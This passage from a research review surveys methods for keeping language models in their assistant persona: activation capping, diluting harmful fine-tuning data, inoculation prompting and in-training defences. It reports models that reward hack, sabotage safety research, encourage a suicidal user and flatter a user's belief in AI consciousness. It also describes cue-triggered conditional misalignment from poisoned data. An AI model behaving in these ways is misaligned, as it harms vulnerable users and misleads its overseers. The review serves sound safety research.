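Harmful answers were more common when the model's first answer was further from the assistant, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 in size. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the correlation squared). Most of the rest presumably depends on which character the model is playing. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, so limiting the distance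 from it should prevent some harm, but the limit will restrict the model as much when it plays an angel as when it plays a demon.

### The capping rule

Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $v$ the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the limit. Capping replaces the activations as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

The product $h \cdot v$ is the model's position on the axis, and higher values are more assistant-like. If the position is above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$. The "cap" is therefore a lower limit on how assistant-like the activations can be, not an upper one.

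Suppose a layer has only two activations, the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the limit is 5.

| | Below the limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (1, 3) | (5, 5) |
| Position, $h \cdot v$ | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| $\min(h \cdot v - 5,\ 0)$ | −2 | 0 |
| Capped activations | (2.2, 4.6) | (5, 5) |
| New position | 5 | 7 |

In the first case the rule adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Ordinary steering with a coefficient of 2 would make the same change, but it would also push the second set of activations, which needed no correction, from position 7 to 9. Capping doesn't change the components of the activations at right angles to the axis, which should encode most of the information about the subject of the conversation.

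### Choosing the limit and the layers

Lu and colleagues based the limit on the positions of 912,000 sample responses, some from the default assistant and many from models playing roles or showing particular traits. They tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these positions, and the 25th best balanced preventing harm with preserving ability.

The percentiles appear to count from the assistant end, because the paper calls the 1st percentile stricter than the 25th and puts the average assistant answer near the 25th. If so, about three quarters of the sample responses fall short of the limit, as do many ordinary assistant answers, because the limit is at their average. The corrections to ordinary answers would usually be small, but capping would be less selective than Anthropic's summary of the research suggests in saying that the method leaves most behaviour untouched.

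Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once. Lu and colleagues tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at various depths. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They reported no capping results for Gemma.

### Fewer harmful answers, with little loss of ability

The main safety test used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to obtain harmful answers. Without intervention, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. *The Assistant Axis* reports that capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Even with a 60% reduction, the models would still give harmful answers to about 26% to 35% of the prompts.

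Lu and colleagues measured ability with 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 general-knowledge questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and 171 emotional-intelligence items. They found no overall loss at the best settings, and some settings slightly raised some scores. These small gains probably mean little, because switching the software that ran the models also changed scores by 2% to 3%. The researchers chose their settings using these same tests, so the balance between safety and ability might look somewhat worse on new ones.

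The safety test consists of deliberate attacks, so it provides little evidence about how a model treats users who mean no harm. Lu and colleagues relied on individual conversations for that. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first, but later claimed that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". Its position on the axis fell during the conversation. When the user spoke of no longer wanting to talk to anyone else, and then of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and missed the signs of a suicidal crisis.

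The researchers replayed the same user messages with capping. Llama still offered support, but it suggested contact with other people and identified the later messages as signs of serious distress. These replies were much better than the original dangerous answer, though the researchers don't claim they were the best possible. Because the user's messages were fixed, the replay can't show how the user would have reacted to the better answers. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) lets the public chat with the default and capped versions of Llama side by side.

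In a small follow-up on Qwen, Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, asked what happens to a model's persona while it reads the user's words. Lu and colleagues had capped activations on every word, including the user's. Beckmann and Butlin capped activations only on the words Qwen wrote, in one conversation that normally leads it to describe itself as conscious. This was enough to keep its answers near the assistant end of the axis, while its activations on the user's words were almost the same as without capping. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that, during the user's turns, the model uses the axis to represent the user instead of its own persona.

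### What capping may take away

None of the four ability tests measures how well a model writes fiction or plays a character. Capping is most likely to harm these uses, because requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. One conversation provides slight evidence that role-play survives in some form. In it, the capped Qwen still accepted the role it was given but refused the harmful requests or offered ethical alternatives. Lu and colleagues did not test whether it played the role well.

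Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, give a reason to expect some loss from capping. Using sparse autoencoders on the small Gemma 3 4B, they found two features that help to separate the assistant's normal manner from immersion in a character. The more influential one was active in 4% of ordinary assistant conversations and in 45% of those where the model played an English teacher, a role close to the assistant. It was active in nearly every conversation where the model played a janitor, a robot or a dog, and in every story.

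When Danilov and colleagues suppressed these features, characters became much simpler and the assistant's usual phrases returned, often with an introduction before the story. They compare the result to the assistant attempting a story instead of writing as the character. Suppression also moved the activations towards the assistant along an axis built much like Lu and colleagues' axis. We can't predict from this experiment how much a capped model's fiction would suffer, because capping is a different intervention, applied to larger models, and Danilov and colleagues used strong changes to make the effects easy to see. Readers could test this directly by comparing stories from capped and uncapped models.

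Creative ability may be hard to protect. In the same study, the more influential feature was also active in 23% of the ordinary assistant conversations in which the user expressed stress and 16% of those in which the user expressed anger. In some emotional conversations, the assistant became theatrical and even wrote stage directions. If immersion makes fiction vivid and also makes a model unreliable with distressed users, a fixed limit can't easily prevent the unreliability without making the fiction less vivid. A developer could relax the limit when a user asks for a story, but would then have to recognise a distressed user who frames a conversation as fiction.

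Capping can also change how a model discusses its own nature. In a conversation Lu and colleagues describe, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were awakening a conscious mind, even after the user mentioned that family members were worried. With capping, the model hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. The researchers don't want models to flatly deny that an AI could have experiences, but they saw the uncapped answers as sycophancy rather than honest inquiry. They did not test whether a capped model can discuss the question openly with a philosopher who is not delusional.

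A second experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows how easily such answers can change. After a conversation in which Qwen had begun speaking as a conscious being, they edited the activations stored from its earlier replies and left the text alone. When they then asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 further questions, an LLM judge rated how far the model had moved from the assistant persona on a scale from 0 to 9, and the edit lowered the rating from 5.5 to 2.1. The persona evidently persists partly through these stored activations. A capped model's modest description of itself is likewise poor evidence about its nature, because the developer's choice of limit helped to produce it.

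Capping also preserves whatever faults the default assistant has. If post-training had made a model as agreeable as the April version of GPT-4o, holding it near its default would keep it agreeable. In Danilov and colleagues' experiments, a feature that made Gemma validate the user's emotions was active in nearly all conversations with the assistant and with all four characters it played. This is partly to be expected because the conversations were mostly emotional, but Danilov and colleagues count the feature among the assistant's own traits. A developer would have to correct such a trait by other means before capping made sense.

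### Open questions and other ways to stabilise a persona

Lu and colleagues did not test capping on the strongest commercial models, on models that reason at length before answering, or with real users. They also assume that one straight line can represent the difference between the assistant and everything else, though they think this is probably wrong. *PersonaManifold* (2026) instead maps about 2,000 personas as points on a curved surface and steers along that surface.

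Capping can also be applied to directions other than the Assistant Axis. Baines and colleagues used it to hold a single trait steady, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adapts it to keep steered models writing coherent English. The adapted version limits the angle between the activations and a chosen direction. To set the limit, the researchers compared a model that describes a concept with one that acts it out. They placed the limit midway between the tails of the two distributions to separate wanted from unwanted behaviour, and they also used it during training.

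All these methods require access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a model from another developer usually doesn't have. Ding and colleagues tried a simpler method, inserting one short exchange into the conversation that reminded the model it is an assistant and gave an example of the expected kind of answer. This restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect did not fade over the periods they tested. Placebo exchanges suggested that the particular reminder was not essential and that the interruption itself may cause much of the effect.

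## Diluting harmful training data with harmless data

Activation capping changes how a model runs but doesn't remove what harmful training put in its weights. A developer can also change the training data. If a few thousand answers containing insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, mixing in many helpful answers should weaken the effect. The persona selection model supports this intuition, because every helpful answer counts as evidence that the Assistant is well-meaning.

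Dilution also happens unintentionally. Companies combine post-training data from many teams and outside suppliers, so an undetected batch of bad examples will usually be a small share of the total. Developers therefore have reason to ask how well the harmless data protects the model.

### Early evidence that harmless data works

Wang and colleagues, who found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, tried both mixing in harmless data and retraining the model later. To test mixing, they kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Subtly wrong health advice caused broad misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code caused only mild misalignment at 75%. They found no misalignment from either kind of data at 5%.

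Retraining a misaligned model on harmless data looked even more effective. After insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, 35 more steps of fine-tuning on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

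When 5% of the data was bad, the test score was still zero, but the toxic persona feature was already much more active. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggested that retraining on a different subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour and does less to reverse the original fine-tuning.

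### Poisonous fish recipes and a code template

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suspected that such models looked cured because the tests used the wrong questions. They had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 normal recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They asked the models eight open-ended questions from the insecure-code experiments, each in its ordinary form and in a version about fish or the sea.

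None of the models gave a misaligned answer to the ordinary questions. But the GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The rate was 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the model had to choose historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner. These three questions were selected from a set of eight and may not represent the whole set. When the questions had no connection to the sea, the model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

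Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that shows only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated the recipe experiment on the small Qwen2.5-7B, which gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions and 17.8% of questions with a marine cue.

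In the recipe data, the harmful and harmless examples look alike except for the fish. Dubiński and colleagues also tested a mixture of two very different kinds of data, the original insecure code and ordinary chat requests with helpful answers from GPT-4.1. They asked the eight questions either plainly or with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With this template, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

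| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| With the template, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the template, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On plain questions, a small share of chat data was enough to make the models look safe. With the template, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by only about a tenth. Some misalignment remained with the template even when insecure code was only 5% of the data. Results on single questions could also differ from the average. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o gave the most misaligned answers at an intermediate share of insecure code, and extra training runs confirmed this pattern.

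Dilution doesn't always eliminate misaligned answers, even to plain questions. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Insecure code may be easier to dilute than medical advice because it looks much less like conversation.

### Retraining after the damage

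A developer who discovers the problem after training can train the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat examples. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the questions used the template, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for plain questions.

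That rate is very low. Three trained models answered each of eight questions 100 times and gave about ten misaligned answers in total, concentrated on two of the questions. Retraining left far less conditional misalignment than mixing did, perhaps because the good examples came last. The two experiments used different training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order. Still, the results fit Wang and colleagues' advice that developers should check the data used near the end of training most carefully.

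The choice of data for retraining also matters. When Epifano continued training a model misaligned by bad medical advice, correct medical answers lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of general chat. Correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well as correct answers to the original ones. A developer who doesn't know what the bad data was about would likely choose general chat, which was less effective here.

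Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from Anthropic, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The training used chat-like prompts and eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents.

### Why a model learns a rule that depends on context

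Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious author wrote 20% of the answers, all of them to coding requests, and a helpful author wrote the rest. A model could learn a weak general tendency, and expect the malicious author 20% of the time whatever the request. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true author, would be

$$-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx 0.50$$

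The model could instead assign the malicious author a probability of 99% for coding requests and 1% for everything else. Its loss would be $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours this second solution. If the malicious author had written all the answers, a model that assigned it a probability of 99% everywhere would also have a loss of about 0.01, and the data would not push the model towards a narrower rule. This explains how harmless data can confine the misbehaviour to one context without weakening it there.

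Dubiński and colleagues propose much the same account, in which fine-tuning on bad data shifts the model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Training on harmless chat counteracts the general shift, but the chat contains no code templates, so it does little to teach the model how to behave when it sees one.

The rule has a narrow trigger, but when a prompt contains that cue, the model shows the full range of emergent misalignment. In terms of the persona selection model, the network seems to have learned two quite different characters, and the context determines which one answers.

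### When more harmless data strengthens the effect

If context-dependent learning works this way, harmless data could even help a model learn a bad habit by showing it when the habit applies. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in several experiments, mostly with Qwen3-8B, a small model.

In the simplest experiment, researchers told a copy of the model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry faint statistical traces of its instructions, which another copy of the same model can pick up in training. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time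 and everyone else in English. Training for as many steps on only the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, so the extra training does not explain the result.

Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple regression model. Let $n_p$ be the number of harmful ("poisoned") examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. Let $q$ measure how closely the clean examples match the harmful ones, from 0 to 1. Two constants, $a$ and $c$, represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. In this experiment, the trigger is the name Michael. The share of the trait that appears when an ordinary chat contains the trigger is

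$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

With 5,000 harmful examples, perfectly matched clean ones ($q = 1$) and the paper's illustrative constants ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), the formula gives these values:

| Clean examples | Share of the trait shown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

Without clean examples, the name and the number task always occur together, and training links the German to the task. The German then never appears in ordinary conversation, which contains no number lists. Clean lists contain the task without the German, so training links the German to the name instead. Completely unrelated data ($q = 0$) provides no such contrast, and the share stays at 3%. Likewise, the German rate in the experiment stayed at 0% when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists.

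Diluting harmful data can also increase misalignment under the prompt used with that data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of cheating on small tasks, with a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under this prompt, 6.7% of the model's later answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. They then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal system prompt. The misalignment rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%, although only 194 examples of cheating remained. Under the normal prompt, the rate was 4.5%.

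These percentages are the highest that each training run reached, and the experiments use small models and data designed to separate the two contexts. In the insecure-code experiments, by contrast, the harmful data causes misalignment on its own. Developers who test a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone can underestimate its effect in a mixture.

### Spreading bad data over more topics

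A developer might also hope that a fixed amount of bad data does less harm when spread thinly across many topics. This is not strictly dilution, but it rests on the same intuition. Nadaf (2026) tested the idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Nadaf first looked for something inside the original model that could make bad behaviour spread between topics. Nadaf ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. The words of the answer were identical, so the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four topics, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which together form a persona subspace. The subspaces for different topics overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where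 1 means identical, while random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.001.

Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none were misaligned, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model's activations produced rates of up to 45.4%. However, removing the shared subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the model may simply have lost the ability to play a bad adviser.

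Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four topics. Training on all four topics together raised the main measure, the log-probability of misaligned answers written in advance, by 128.2. Training a separate adapter on each topic's share and adding the four adapters together raised it by 115.6. Nadaf concludes that spreading a fixed amount of bad data across topics increases broad misalignment rather than reduces it.

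The evidence for this is weak. A harmless four-topic mixture raised the same score by 115.2, so about 90% of the rise had nothing to do with bad data. When Nadaf also accounted for how probable good answers had become, the result reversed, and the separately trained adapters came out worse than joint training. The answers the models wrote are also inconclusive. An LLM judge found 26.9% of them misaligned after training on four topics and 15.4% on average after training on one, but the difference could be due to chance. One pair of topics, code and finance, reached 41.0%. The experiment doesn't show that spreading bad data makes it more harmful, but it also gives developers no reason to think that spreading makes it safer.

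### Three attempts to edit the misalignment out

Subtracting the entire weight difference after harmful fine-tuning would restore the original model, but would also remove anything useful the fine-tuning had taught. Nadaf therefore tried three narrower edits to the weights. The first was meant to remove the model's bad disposition while keeping its ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced that ability more than the disposition. The second subtracted only the 0.3% of the weight difference that lay in the persona subspace, and it did not reduce broad misalignment.

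The third edit shows why developers should be careful about calling a model repaired. Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write into the model's activations, then added it back to the activations in increasing amounts. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, although a model that had lost the disposition should have needed a larger dose. About 97% of the structure had formed again inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

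All three edits translated the subspace from activations into weights in the same way. Nadaf also found weight directions in which the harmful fine-tuning was much more concentrated, but did not try editing those after training. A better-targeted edit might therefore succeed. The results come from one 14-billion-weight model, fine-tuned only with adapters, and the conclusions about the edits rest on log-probabilities rather than judged answers. Fine-tuning this model on insecure code produced only 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, no more than the educational version of the same code did, so the model reproduces the original phenomenon poorly.

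### Defences during training

It may be easier to prevent misalignment than to remove it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could apply while a customer fine-tunes its model. They trained models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence should stop the misbehaviour from spreading but still let the model learn the data, so they also measured how well it learned the bad advice, as a stand-in for any specialised task a customer might want.

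One defence, a KL penalty, adds a training penalty when the model's word probabilities differ from the original model's. Another adds an "evil" steering vector during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction, and removes the vector afterwards. Other defences dilute the training data by inserting harmless examples at regular intervals. These examples can be a random sample, a selected set or on-policy data, which has answers written by the model being trained. Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the model's activations, which had almost no effect on misalignment. They tried inoculation prompts too, which reduced misalignment only modestly in the smaller of their two main models.

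To select examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared an aligned model with several that they had deliberately misaligned. For each example they measured the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is high when a model finds the answer improbable, and calculated

$$s = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{misaligned}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents a very low loss from dominating the score. A high score marks an answer that the aligned model would readily give and the misaligned ones would not. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered these out. The figures below are averages over the four datasets for Qwen2.5-7B.

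| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| "Evil" vector during training | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| 5% random harmless data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| 5% on-policy harmless data | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |

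The first two defences kept the answers coherent but interfered with learning. On a synthetic task in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings, a model trained with the KL penalty scored at most 1%, while one trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored at least 30%. The penalty did not hinder learning to answer questions in Faroese, so it may interfere only when a task contradicts what the model has already learned. In reinforcement learning, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but training with the "evil" vector left it at 66% or lowered it to 38%, depending on the vector's strength.

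All three kinds of harmless data let the model learn the trained subject fully. Their weakness was incoherent answers, especially with the random sample, where these became more common as the researchers added more data. Selection looked like a good remedy in the 7-billion-weight model but helped little in the 32-billion-weight version, where 4.5% of answers were misaligned with 5% selected data, compared with 5.2% with random data. It helped more when the researchers added much more data. On-policy data did about as well against misalignment in the larger model (5.1%), and only 1.8% of answers were incoherent, compared with 7.4% for random data. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between the defences mean little.

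### Harmless examples that share the harmful context

In their comparison, Kaczér and colleagues used standard questions without cues from the training data. Mai and Kaczér later added such cues. With a model trained on bad security advice, the user might mention being busy changing passwords before asking how to make a quick buck. With 20% random harmless data in the training, the misalignment rate was low on ordinary questions but rose sharply when a single cue sentence was added.

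ContextLift is a remedy based on the idea that the model has learned to associate a context with bad answers. It copies a sentence about the user's situation from the customer's data, such as a worry about security alerts, and attaches it to an unrelated harmless question, keeping the good answer the same. Half of the added harmless examples have such a sentence attached, so the total amount of training does not change.

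| Subject of the bad advice | Random data, no cue | Random data, with cue | ContextLift, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9% | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| Law | 2.9% | 41.9% | 6.1% |
| Medicine | 5.6% | 58.2% | 12.8% |

Repeating the harmless examples without the extra sentence made no difference, so the benefit came from the context that sentence added. Extra sentences taken from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit. This suggests that much of what the model had learned was to respond badly to any user who describes a situation before asking a question.

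ContextLift preserved the narrow behaviour, as its designers intended. The models still gave bad advice at least 93% of the time when users asked about the trained subject. Most of the remaining misaligned answers to cued questions were bad advice about the cue. The tests cover only one small model. The method can only protect against contexts that appear in the customer's prompts, so it would miss a trigger such as an unusual output format.

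Other researchers have tried to prevent misalignment without adding data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests stopping fine-tuning early. It followed seven training runs on insecure code that eventually produced emergent misalignment, and found that on average the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped in time and kept at least 90% of the task performance. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) dilutes the weights instead, by merging a misaligned adapter with an unrelated harmless one. Merging removed misaligned answers to general questions before it removed the narrow bad advice, so a developer should also test such a merged model with cues from the original subject.

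Dilution also requires the developer to recognise harmless data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems that no reader would call harmful. As the training answers became more obviously wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The researchers also trained models on false versions of single facts, and a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of each dataset. Carelessly chosen "harmless" data could therefore worsen the problem it was meant to reduce.

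### What a lower rate is worth

The benefit of dilution depends on how often users supply the cue. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of plain test questions and 22.3% of those with the code template. If these rates held in a chat service where 1% of prompts resembled the template, about 0.6% of all answers would be misaligned. In a programming tool where every prompt resembled it, the rate would be 22.3%. Real users ask fewer provocative questions than researchers do, so the true rates would probably be lower, but the gap between the two products could be just as wide.

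Dilution can therefore make a model much safer in most conversations, which gives developers good reason to use it. But a low score on ordinary questions doesn't show that the harmful disposition is gone. The test would also have to include the right cue, such as a question about a fishing trip, and a developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad is unlikely to think of it.

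## Explaining away bad examples during training: inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the requests in harmful training data and leaves the bad answers as they are, so the developer doesn't have to find good examples to dilute them. During training, each request includes an instruction to behave badly, which the developer removes afterwards. The educational control in the original insecure-code experiment worked in much the same way, since the flawed code seemed to do little damage to the model when the user had asked for it.

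Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with GPT-4.1, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used small open models. One of the behaviours Wichers and colleagues wanted to prevent was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The example below is invented but follows their coding experiment.

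| | Ordinary training | With an inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. It must return 5 for the inputs 3 and 5. | The same request, plus "Make the code pass this test and fail on all other inputs." |
| Answer the model learns | A function that always returns 5 | The same function |
| Requests after training | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests, without the extra sentence |

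### Why the added sentence changes what a model learns

Training raises the probability of each example answer, and it pushes harder when that probability is low. Suppose a model can write either an honest function or a cheating one, and the cheating one has probability $p$. The loss on a cheating example is $-\ln p$, and the push towards cheating is proportional to $1-p$. If $p$ is 1%, the loss is 4.6 and the push is 0.99. If the added sentence raises $p$ to 60%, the loss falls to 0.5 and the push to 0.40.

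Training therefore pushes the model less strongly to change, and because the remaining push occurs only when the sentence is present, the model can learn to cheat on request. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They tested it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to mathematics problems. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the opposite effect.

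The meaning of the prompt affects whether inoculation works. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar one that only described a model writing code for users did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. The inoculation prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit sentence about Spanish, although "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. A prompt's effect seems to depend on what the model already associates with it.

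Some of the apparent success of inoculation may also come from testing the model under a different prompt from the one used in training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) examined seven setups and found that even an arbitrary prompt, if it is the same in every training example, can keep a model from showing what it has learned when the prompt is absent. This affects wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's apparent success this explains, and the share seems to vary strongly between setups.

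### What the first experiments prevented

Tan and colleagues used one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to inoculate GPT-4.1 against emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of insecure code, one of reward hacking, and one of unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in their training data. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. To prevent that as well, a developer would need a prompt that described insecure code.

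Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent the narrow behaviour itself in four settings:

| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass one visible test | Reward hacking | More correct solutions and less hacking |
| Restaurant reviews in which those mentioning ambience always scored high | Judging a review by whether it mentions ambience | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
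| Sums in which the user's proposed answer was always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced agreement |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | Four of five prompts beat a safety instruction added only after training |

Although every training example in the coding experiment was a hack, Qwen2-7B solved more problems correctly after training than before with two of the four inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model learned code syntax and instruction following from the hacks without learning to hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking, such as a ban on C#, worked much less well.

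The researchers recommend choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour before training. This measure's correlation with later protection was 0.57 for hacking in one model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for the reviews. The method failed for Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and did not hack under any of the prompts. Wording also had effects that would be hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

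The sycophancy result may be weaker than it looks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that to correct a user, a model must both reject the false claim and supply the right answer. On the same kind of arithmetic task, rebuilt to rule out shortcuts, inoculated models rarely made genuine corrections. This makes sense if the training data contains only users who are right, because inoculation can stop a model from learning to agree with everyone, but the data has no examples of how to disagree.

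### Use in reinforcement learning

Anthropic has used the method on a larger scale. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned, even sabotaging safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

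Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and ran each condition five times. Models trained without inoculation became more misaligned as they learned to cheat. Models trained with a prompt saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour also cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

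In an earlier replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models and found that reward hacking caused misalignment only inconsistently. Jose and Stastny report that this study found no measurable benefit from inoculation. But among the models trained with hints about the hacks, the most misaligned averaged only 4% to 6% on the misalignment tests, so there was little misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

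Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. After learning to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment, which they were meant to break. Adding the inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning still helped the models trained on the documents, though one version of the prompt worked unreliably.

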